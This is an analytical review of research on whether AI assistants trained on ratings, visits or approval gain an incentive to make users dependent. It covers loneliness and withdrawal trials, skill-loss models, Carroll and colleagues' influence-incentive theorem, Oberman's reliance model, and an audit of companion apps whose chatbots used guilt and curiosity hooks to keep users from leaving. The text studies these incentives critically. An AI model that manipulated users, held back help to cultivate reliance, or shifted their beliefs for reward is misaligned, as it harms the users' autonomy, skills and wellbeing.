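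Loneliness could lead people to companion chatbots, or the chatbots could make them lonelier. Following the same people for a year helps a little in distinguishing the two. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a twelve-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries that found signs of both effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with people. But only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. Of those who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had given up chatbots altogether, which suggests that many people can leave.

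These relationships can also meet users' emotional needs. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those who felt closely bonded with it. The closer the bond, the more the AI met their need to feel cared for and connected. Loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. This was a single survey, so it can't show whether a closer bond made the AI more satisfying or people grew close to it because it satisfied them.

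### Relief from loneliness and two weeks without AI

Some randomised studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, an overview on an app company's website, reports experiments in which people felt less lonely after briefly using a companion chatbot, with a benefit similar to that of a conversation with a human. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested an AI well-being tool with students at several universities. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but slightly faster in the group with the tool, whereas critics of chatbots would predict the opposite. The standardised effect was only 0.03.

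SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a less encouraging trial, in which psychologists assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting another new student, chatting with a purpose-built AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The AI companion did no better or worse than the journal.

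People can become dependent on an AI system that gives them relief, just as a painkiller can work and still be hard to give up. To find out whether people have come to need an AI system, researchers have to take it away from its users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Most participants (84 per cent) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

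Without AI, people became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely relative to the one-day group. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Their working hours and emotional state did not change detectably. Some asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group and felt more competent and more in control of their lives.

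W − U was slightly negative for loneliness, meaning these people did a little better without the AI. The study still supports the idea that everyday use crowds out human contact, and the effect was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account longer. But people could apparently regain that contact within two weeks, which would be surprising if they had lost the ability to manage without AI.

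Two features of the study probably make withdrawal look easier than it is. Only people willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week could take part, so those most dependent on it may have stayed away. The researchers also measured hours worked but not the quality of the work. If the café owner spent her usual three hours on the accounts without ChatGPT but made twice as many mistakes, this measure would not show the difference. More people left the one-day group than the two-week group before the final survey, although the results were similar when the researchers corrected for this.

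### Addiction and slow influence

These results do not show that people become addicted to chatbots. Feeling sadder at the end of a conversation is not in itself a disorder. Kirk and colleagues note that severe addiction involves pursuing something despite harm, while their participants suffered no measurable harm on average. They suggest that displacement, in which a chatbot takes time from better activities, may be a better description.

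The first premise doesn't require addiction, however. The pupils in the mathematics trial did worse without GPT-4, regardless of whether they felt any craving for it. The distinction mainly limits claims about emotional dependence, where most of the evidence is about feelings and intentions rather than an inability to cope.

The argument for cultivated dependence also often assumes that a system could change people through many small steps that nobody notices, but small influences do not necessarily add up when repeated. The trials give mixed evidence of gradual change. In the trial of an affirming AI by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then persisted. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and faster with warmer models, but mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

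This doubt is most relevant to epistemic dependence and to cases like Alice's, in which an assistant gradually changes what its user wants. It matters less for skills. If an assistant always does the café owner's accounts, her skill can stagnate without the assistant persuading her of anything. The influence also wasn't covert in most of the trials that increased attachment. People could see that the chatbot was warm or agreeable, and they liked it for that reason.

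### How much depends on the system's behaviour

Training can change what an AI system does but not the fact that help is available, so the comparisons that matter most for the rest of the argument are between two versions of an AI. For emotional dependence, these comparisons show real but modest effects, and the model's manner may matter less than the subject of the conversation. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, discussing emotional subjects instead of politics increased reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a relationship-seeking manner did. The difference between topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

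The researchers chose those topics, whereas in ordinary use people mostly choose their own, though a system can influence the subject. An accounting assistant could ask the café owner how she is coping and let the conversation move from her receipts to her divorce. Shi and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer AI for personal matters if their chatbot had more often validated their feelings, shown empathy or expressed affection. But users who share more feelings give a chatbot more to validate, so part of this pattern probably reflects how much users share.

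In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at half the maximum strength of the steering vector and were lower at full strength, perhaps because people found so much warmth off-putting. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 stood at about 0.28 on this scale, where 0 is the behaviour of the unmodified test model and 1 is full strength. Training that rewarded attachment would therefore tend to favour a moderately friendly assistant over a clingy one. This would be harder to recognise as a problem, because many people also want moderate friendliness. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to attachment.

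The system's behaviour may matter more for practical dependence. In the experiments with fractions, the assistant supplied an answer whenever someone asked for one, so we can't separate the effect of its behaviour from that of the users' choices. An assistant that offered hints first might avoid much of the loss if hints protected people's skills, but it would help less if the people who asked for hints were simply more determined. The mathematics trial avoids this problem because it compared different kinds of AI help, and pupils with the scaffolded tutor were harmed less. Whether an assistant teaches or simply answers can therefore affect what people can do without it. This was also the only difference between the two policies in the café owner's example.

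## Whether dependent users bring more reward

In the café owner's example, the assistant earned the same reward on the first Sunday whether it taught her or did the accounts for her. But real users may notice that a system is giving them less than they wanted, and rate it lower or leave. The second premise therefore holds only if the extra visits from dependent users earn enough reward to make up for whatever the system loses by making people dependent.

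### Explaining or holding back

Suppose a user gets stuck on a spreadsheet formula every week. Her assistant can give her a working formula and explain how to write the next one, or give her the formula alone. Its reward is her rating of each visit, which is 1.0 with the explanation and 0.7 without it. If the assistant explains, she returns in only 50 per cent of later weeks, because she can often manage alone, compared with 90 per cent if it doesn't.

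Over H weeks, without discounting, the expected rewards are:

explain: 1 + 0.5(H − 1)

hold back: 0.7 + (0.9 × 0.7)(H − 1) = 0.7 + 0.63(H − 1)

Holding back scores 0.3 lower than explaining in the first week and 0.13 higher in every later week. Its total is still behind after three weeks but is ahead after four, by 2.59 to 2.50. A developer would therefore train the assistant to hold back only if they counted at least four weeks of ratings.

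A dissatisfied user may also leave for good. If 1 per cent of the users who get no explanation do so each week, the 0.63 shrinks by 1 per cent a week. The totals then change as follows:

| Weeks counted | Explain | Hold back, nobody leaves | Hold back, 1% leave each week | Hold back, 5% leave each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
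| 10 | 5.50 | 6.37 | 6.09 | 5.13 |
| 52 | 26.50 | 32.83 | 25.71 | 11.80 |

At 1 per cent, holding back earns more reward only for horizons of 4 to 44 weeks. Beyond that, so many users have left that the early gains no longer cover the loss. Holding back can earn more only at rates up to just under 4 per cent, so at 5 per cent it never does. A longer horizon can therefore create the incentive to hold back and then remove it.

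The result also depends on how often people return after an explanation. If they returned in at least 63 per cent of weeks, explaining would bring more reward at every horizon, even if nobody ever left. A good explanation might bring people back that often by leading them to harder questions. Whether dependent users bring more reward therefore depends partly on how people behave, and the answer could differ between a spreadsheet assistant and a language tutor.

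### What the reward counts

Suppose the developer replaces the ratings with a reward of 1 for every week in which the user gets her formula right, with or without the assistant. Either kind of reply solves the problem when she visits. When she doesn't visit, she succeeds 90 per cent of the time if she has had the explanation and never if she hasn't. The expected reward for a later week is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95 after explaining and 0.90 after holding back, so explaining earns more.

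The developer probably cannot see the formulas the user writes alone. If the reward counts only logged successes, a later week is worth 0.5 after explaining and 0.9 after holding back, so holding back earns more reward. The user behaves the same whether the reward counts all her successes or only the logged ones, and a company could call either measure "weekly success". But counting only logged successes treats every week without a visit as a failure, including the weeks when she no longer needed help.

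Dividing successes by visits would remove the incentive to hold back, since both policies would score 1. It would also remove any incentive to explain.

"User outcome" can mean something about a person's life or something about her use of a product. Exam results and blood pressure can still be measured after she stops using the product, but return visits, ratings, logged successes and minutes of listening are recorded only while she uses it. Even a welfare measure becomes a measure of use if the developer collects it only from people who are still using the product.

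Even if the outcome is measured everywhere, explaining may not earn more reward than holding back. If the user succeeded alone only 70 per cent of the time after an explanation, a later week would earn 0.85, compared with 0.90 for holding back. (The two policies tie at 80 per cent.) With holding back, she would get more formulas right but remain unable to write any herself. She may want that, but a developer who wants her to learn would have to reward unaided performance as well.

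In this example, she depends on the AI only to write formulas that she couldn't write before. The second premise can be true even if nobody loses a skill, as long as the reward is higher when people don't learn one.

### Whether dependence is useful for almost any goal

If dependence helped with nearly every goal, the choice of reward would matter much less than the spreadsheet example suggests. Some researchers make a similar claim about power, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. They argue that money, survival and control over resources help with so many goals that capable agents will tend to seek them, whatever their ultimate aims. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) attribute the hypothesis about power to Omohundro (2008) and others, and offer a formal theory of it.

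Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward. They take a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They then count the shuffled versions in which a given action is best. If one action keeps open a copy of every option that another offers, and more besides, it is best in at least as many versions. A terminal state, which an agent can never leave, offers only one option. An agent that maximises its average reward over a very long time will therefore avoid a given terminal state under most reward functions. In a small example, Turner and colleagues showed that this holds for at least half of the shuffled versions, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the figure to three quarters.

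Suppose the café owner's relationship with her assistant can settle into four lasting conditions: she uses it for accounts, for tax advice or for company, or she has left. If four different rewards are assigned to these conditions at random, then in three quarters of cases the assistant gets the most reward by keeping her as a user.

But this argument treats the user's departure as a single outcome. After she leaves, she might do her accounts well, do them badly or hire an accountant. If the reward distinguishes between these outcomes, leaving opens as many possibilities as staying, and the argument no longer favours keeping her. The argument works only if the reward stops when she leaves. It then applies to many reward measures, because clicks, ratings, minutes of use and logged successes all require her to keep using the system.

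Even then, a typical visit has to add to the reward. A company that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing behind every reply might earn most from subscribers who rarely open the app, though it would still lose their fees if they cancelled.

An assistant can also keep users by being useful, without making them dependent, and the theorems don't settle which method would bring more reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet formally understands if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Their results concern optimal policies in finite environments and give equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, whereas developers choose rewards for a reason. Dependence is therefore arguably instrumentally useful across rewards that a system collects through continued use, but there is little reason to extend this claim to goals in general.

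### Habit, addiction and the freedom to leave

In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, past consumption of a good builds up a stock, and a larger stock increases the desire to consume now. An addiction is harmful if the stock makes the person worse off later, and beneficial if it makes her better off, as a developing taste for music might. A seller who earns money from each use gains from a larger stock in both cases, and could not tell from sales figures alone whether the addiction was harmful or beneficial.

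Becker and Murphy assume that consumers foresee what their habits will do to them. Later models of online platforms usually drop this assumption and divide the user into an impulsive part and a reflective one. In a model summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, content differs in its value and its "moreishness", or how strongly it makes people want more. People use some content heavily even though it does them little good, and a platform can mistake that overuse for enjoyment.

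Users in such models can leave, which limits how far a platform can profit from impulsive use. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which people use the platform only while they gain more from it than they lose. If the platform pushes impulsive use past that point, they quit, and it may discover the problem only after they have gone. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) adds that heavy use can wear out a person's interest, so a recommender that aims for long-term engagement may do better by suggesting a break.

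A user can train the system in return by refusing what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game between users and an algorithm that maximises engagement. The user's reflective side decides whether to start an item, and her impulsive side decides how long to continue. Suppose tempting items hold her for 30 minutes and useful ones for 10. If she accepts every item, the algorithm has no reason to offer the useful ones. She has to refuse more than two thirds of the tempting items before they bring in less time than the useful ones, and she loses whatever enjoyment the refused items offered.

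Trying to change the algorithm's objective is worthwhile for a user only if she looks far enough ahead. Below a critical horizon, which depends on the user, she ends up following that objective instead. Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight she needs. One of his examples is a therapy chatbot that validates its users' feelings in a way that prolongs conversations and delays progress. People who come to such a chatbot in distress would probably struggle to plan months ahead.

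*Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, by Adorno, Moharir and Kandala, describes a simulation in which agents trained on engagement gave lonely users immediate relief without improving their underlying state. The simulation's rules make harm build up with repeated short-term comfort, so it illustrates the incentive but gives no evidence that comfort harms real people.

### Skill loss when people choose how much to delegate

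The addiction models are mainly about what people want. Two models from 2026 deal with what they can do. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow a learner who does some tasks herself and hands the rest to an AI system. Practice raises her skill, delegation lets it decay, and she delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does alone. If θ is her skill, p the share of tasks she delegates and θₐ the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1, then:

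dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and κ sets how fast the user changes her habits. The squared terms in the second equation are the losses from her own work and from the AI's work, so p rises whenever the loss from her own work is larger.

If p stays fixed, her skill settles at a single level. If p responds to results, the two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. For example, with an AI skill of 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4, delegating 30 per cent of her tasks, does better at first than she would have alone but eventually loses her skill. Better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to this outcome.

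The model doesn't reward the AI for making her dependent, but a provider paid for each task would earn most if she delegated everything. How much the provider could gain by encouraging her to delegate depends on where she starts. If she starts near the boundary between becoming skilled and becoming dependent, a slight push towards delegation would be enough, because her own responses to results would then lead her to dependence. The same push would change little if she started far from the boundary, because she would reach the same outcome without it. Training compares policies, so its effect depends on the extra reward from pushing her, which may be much smaller than the difference in reward between dependent users and independent ones.

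Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe general patterns and have not fitted it to people's actual behaviour. The model assumes that someone who never uses AI will eventually reach perfect skill, so it overstates the long-run harm of delegation for a café owner who would never have found time to learn bookkeeping.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to put into their work. AI help lets them put in less effort, which builds their skill more slowly. More help raises output at any given level of skill, but over time it can lower skill, in some conditions by enough to reduce output overall. A reward based on what a person and her assistant produce together could therefore count against dependence if it covered a long enough period to include the fall in output, whereas a reward for each use of the assistant would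 not.

However, higher output may not mean higher profit. Aouad and colleagues cite a model of employers and workers in which the most profitable arrangement can reduce workers' long-term skill. An employer who pays for the AI may therefore do little to restrain a provider who benefits from dependence.

### Return visits as evidence of value

Many developers would object that people come back to things that are good for them. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, turn this objection into a method. They accept that clicks and viewing time mix impulse with real benefit, but they argue that the two have different effects on later visits. Impulsive enjoyment brings a person back soon or not at all, while the pull of something useful lasts. In their model, the rate at which a user visits is

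μ + Σ(α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))

where μ is a base rate, the sum runs over her past visits and t is the time since each one. α₁ is the pull of impulse and α₂ the pull of usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which they fade.

The simulations mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, so after one unit of time about 2 per cent of the initial impulsive pull remains, compared with 37 per cent of the useful pull. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits will reveal both kinds of pull. Recommending what their method identified as useful gave simulated users the greatest possible benefit. Recommending for engagement gave them little more than half as much when impulse and usefulness conflicted even slightly.

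The method depends on the pull of impulse fading faster than the pull of usefulness. When Agarwal and colleagues set the two to fade at the same speed, the method could no longer separate a user's impulsive tastes from her useful ones. Their model also excludes long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning regardless of what they get from the platform. They warn against maximising daily users alone, because a platform could do that by making every session tempting enough to bring people back the next day.

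Dependence is a further problem because it also keeps users coming back over the long term. A sensible user opens her assistant when W − U, the gap between how well she does with it and without it, is large enough to be worth the trouble. Her return visits therefore reflect the whole gap, including any part that comes from lost ability. If the assistant teaches her, the gap narrows and she visits less, although she is better off. A café owner who has returned every Sunday for three years is probably getting something of value, but no one can tell from her visits whether she would have needed them if the assistant had taught her.

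Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, and expect that, on average, return visits are a better guide to usefulness than engagement is. That is plausible for a news feed, where a bored reader can easily go elsewhere, but less convincing for an assistant that affects how well its users cope without it.

### How users rate disempowering conversations

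There is little direct evidence on whether dependent users bring more reward. The largest relevant study is *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group. They used an AI model to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. It might also replace her value judgements, for example by declaring her partner toxic, or take over her actions, for example by writing every message she sends to someone she is dating.

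According to Anthropic's summary, severe cases involving beliefs occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, those involving value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and those involving actions in about 1 in 6,000.

The researchers classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on a distorted value judgement or on the AI's scripts. Those signs often included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. But the share was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

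A system trained on immediate ratings would thus have some incentive to take over people's decisions. Waiting for later ratings might correct this when users come to regret what they did. It would not help when the system had changed users' beliefs, because those users continued to approve.

These comparisons include only conversations that users chose to rate, and users are more likely to rate a conversation that stands out. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. The pattern appeared across all subject areas, so higher ratings for personal topics do not fully explain it. But many users had asked for a script or a verdict and may have given a thumbs up because they got one.

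The ratings also concern distortion, which is different from dependence. On the study's reliance scale, severe cases appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. These users consulted Claude over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, about everything from legal problems to whether to shower or eat first, and some were distressed about message limits. Any system rewarded for use would get a great deal of reward from them. But someone in a crisis may use Claude constantly because she has little other support, so these cases don't show that reliance caused the heavy use.

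Instead of training directly on raw ratings, companies often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. The researchers tested one such model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the model to choose among them. The share of chosen replies that were disempowering changed little as the number of replies to choose from grew. The model therefore did not simply reproduce the users' bias, but it did little to reduce disempowering replies either.

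### Goodbyes on companion apps

Companion apps offer a more direct test of whether pressure keeps people using a system. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps and then say goodbye. On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure to get the user to stay. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this. The audit can't show whether the companies designed these replies or training produced them.

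De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same tactics, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average results were:

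| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral farewell did. The curiosity hook worked best, raising the average time spent from 16 seconds to 98, and it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect, and anger explained part of the increase in messages across all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just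 being polite.

The intentions to quit show which tactics might drive users away. Neediness and coercion made people much more inclined to quit, and complaining did so to a lesser degree. The curiosity hook did not detectably increase intentions to quit, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. In the spreadsheet example, holding back stopped bringing more reward once it drove away about 4 per cent of users a week. Coercive goodbyes may well exceed a limit of that kind, while the hook may not. Training a system on both session length and retention would then give it an incentive to keep the hook and drop the tactics that users resent.

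This comparison is rough, because the intentions concern an imaginary app and don't translate into a weekly rate at which users leave. The experiments also measured only a few extra minutes at the end of one conversation. They did not test whether people came back the next day or became less able to do without the chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues note that sessions on companion apps are about as long as those on gaming platforms, but that the apps lose many of their users in the long run.

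## How the length of the training horizon changes the incentive

A curiosity hook gets someone to keep talking within seconds, but the benefit to an assistant of not teaching its user comes only over the following weeks. The third premise is that training counts rewards far enough ahead to include that benefit. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and her unhealthy meals, formally describe how the horizon affects the incentive to change a user.

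### A decision process in which the user can change

Problems in reinforcement learning usually take the form of a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the person behind the reward can change as well. It has five parts:

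- S, the states of the outside world, such as which of the café owner's receipts are still unsorted
- Θ, the cognitive states she can be in, each written θ, covering any preferences, beliefs or emotions that affect how she judges the system
- A, the system's actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each cognitive state

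The same action can now score well with one version of the café owner and badly with another. A developer who adds up rewards over a horizon of H steps is therefore choosing which version's scores to count, perhaps without realising it. One option, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on clicks roughly follow this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

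They say a policy influences a person if it changes how her cognitive states are likely to develop, compared with the system taking no action (the inaction baseline). An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences her.

This definition is broad enough to include both good influence, such as a tutor's, and side effects. For example, if the best policy were to act at random, and random actions changed people, the objective would count as creating an influence incentive. Cultivated dependence also requires that the change in the user itself raised the reward.

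### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Leaving Bob alone for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of 100(H − 2). Leaving him alone earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but less over three (30 against 100) or ten (100 against 800). For any horizon above two, turning Bob into a believer earns more real-time reward, although he would have objected at the start.

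A critic could reply that if Bob dreads becoming a believer, his first score should be far below −100, and even lower for longer horizons. But the believer could raise his own scores in response, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that both versions use the same scale.

In another of the paper's examples, real-time reward favours a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. Before the change, she scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Afterwards, she scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Because the change raises both scores, training would favour changing her. Training could favour reliance on an assistant in the same way if users rate it more kindly as they come to rely on it.

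We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's table for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer is deciding whether to nudge her to exercise, which she would dislike now but be glad of once she has more energy. The two problems are mathematically identical, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and not of converting Bob.

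### Scoring by first or last preferences

One possible remedy is to score every step by the preferences the person had at the start, so that changing them doesn't directly raise the score. This works if Bob starts in his natural state. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy keeps showing them to him and would convert him again if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained.

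Lock-in can also mean keeping people from experiences that might change their minds. The paper describes a cooking game in which players come to like whatever task they do. A player who at first cares only about delivering plates might happen to pick up an onion and begin to enjoy that job too. A robot that maximises the player's initial preferences has an incentive to block the player's way to the onions. If the café owner says when she signs up that she has no interest in bookkeeping, an assistant scored by that answer could score higher by never letting her try it.

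Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though his real-time reward would be −10 per step.

Final reward scores the whole interaction by the preferences the person ends up with. This gives the system even more to gain from persuasion, although people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. Even with a horizon of a single step, converting Bob already earns a reward of 100, because Bob scores it after he has become a believer, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the standard way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate a reply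 after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

### A theorem about long horizons

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. Their Theorem 1 covers cases with a finite number of states and actions, deterministic outcomes, and only two cognitive states, the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁. One influence action, available in some state the system can reach, permanently moves the person from θ₀ to θ₁.

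Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Let s* be the state of the world just after the influence action. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > 0

where s₀ is the starting state and the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never take the influence action. In words, the changed person can bring more reward per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could. Then, for any sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

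The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action, performs it, and then follows a policy at least as good as π. The route and the action may reduce reward, but only by a fixed amount, which doesn't change the average over an endless run. The advantage afterwards grows with every step. If influencing someone initially yields C less reward than leaving her alone, and then d more per step, it yields more in total after more than C/d further steps. For Bob, C is 110 and d is 90, so two further steps are enough.

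### How well the assumptions fit dependence

The theorem relies mainly on the condition on long-run averages, which is a demanding version of the second premise. Dependent users have to bring more reward indefinitely. The theorem assumes this advantage rather than proving it, and shows that a long enough horizon will make dependence worth creating even if the advantage is small.

This condition fails when users leave. In the spreadsheet example with 1 per cent of users leaving each week, the average reward from holding back eventually falls to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. Holding back still earned more at horizons of 4 to 44 weeks, which shows that the condition, though sufficient for the incentive, isn't necessary.

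Some kinds of dependence are much harder to reverse than others. People who gave up AI for two weeks seem to have regained some human contact, which suggests that the loss of contact can reverse quickly. Skill may be harder to recover. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, under its standard settings, someone whose skill equals the AI's (0.5) is on the boundary between becoming skilled and becoming dependent if she delegates a third of her tasks. If she delegates more than that, she becomes dependent and doesn't recover without outside intervention. The boundary is lower for less skilled learners, so an early push towards delegation could have a lasting effect on a beginner.

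Using two cognitive states and guaranteed outcomes is also a simplification, because dependence develops by degrees and chance affects whether it develops at all. The theorem concerns changes in what a person wants, while the café owner may only lose skill, but this difference matters less. A DR-MDP could include her skill in the outside state s, and the same argument about a fixed loss and a permanent gain would still work.

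Bob's case doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions either, because he recovers as soon as the system stops. Real-time reward favours never stopping. The incentive depends on how fast the effect fades compared with how much reward it brings in, and a more recent model formalises this comparison.

### Reliance that grows and fades

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice. The user follows the advice in a fraction ε of her behaviour and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. In each round the system either answers as helpfully as it can or sends a slightly less useful message that cultivates reliance. The fraction then changes as follows:

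εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance (zero for a plain answer), and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The system's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance gets c less approval in the current round, but a user with reliance ε gives αε more approval to any message.

Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message adds αη to the next round's approval, and a shrinking amount to each round after that if reliance fades. The message pays for itself if the discount factor γ is above

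γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.1 and no fading, the threshold is 0.5. The best policy always answers at γ = 0.45, but at γ = 0.55 it cultivates for two rounds, raising reliance to 0.19, and answers from then on. If reliance builds ten times more slowly (η = 0.01), the threshold rises to about 0.91. With η still at 0.01, a fading rate of 5 per cent per round raises the threshold to about 0.95, and a rate of 10 per cent raises it to 1, so no discount factor below 1 makes cultivation worthwhile. Fading removes the incentive whenever cδ is at least as large as αη.

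The length of the horizon also affects how much reliance the system cultivates. With η = 0.1 and no fading, the best policy keeps cultivating until reliance reaches at least a third at γ = 0.6, and at least eight ninths at γ = 0.9. With fading, the best policy may never stop cultivating, as in one case Oberman computed where it keeps reliance near two thirds.

Sessions of fixed length have a threshold too. At γ = 0.95 and η = 0.01, without fading, the best policy never cultivates in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. An early cultivating message lowers immediate reward by 0.1 and raises later reward by about 0.097 over 15 rounds or 0.102 over 16. Real sessions wouldn't have so sharp a threshold, but the example shows that evaluators could find nothing wrong with a system in short sessions and learn little about how training on longer ones would shape it.

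Oberman considers resetting reliance at regular intervals, which he likens to wiping the system's memory, but wiping an assistant's memory doesn't erase its user's habits. The reset would remove the incentive to build reliance mainly because training would no longer count rewards from later sessions, and a developer could arrange that without wiping anything. A cap on reliance would limit how much control the user can lose, but it would leave an incentive to build reliance up to the cap. Checking messages one at a time is even less useful, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the user would have done anyway.

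The model assumes that reliance raises approval, which is the second premise again. If α is zero, the system never cultivates reliance. The model also assumes that no user ever leaves, and it defines reliance as following advice, not as being unable to manage without it. Oberman leaves out skills that fade through disuse, and notes that neither resets nor caps would protect them.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

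A longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible. If someone's habits take twenty conversations to change, training a system on five at a time can't reward a plan to change them, because the result falls outside the horizon. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same is true of good influence, such as teaching a difficult concept.

A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile where it was already possible, as with Bob. The system can convert him in one step, but doing so yields more reward than leaving him alone only when the horizon is at least three steps.

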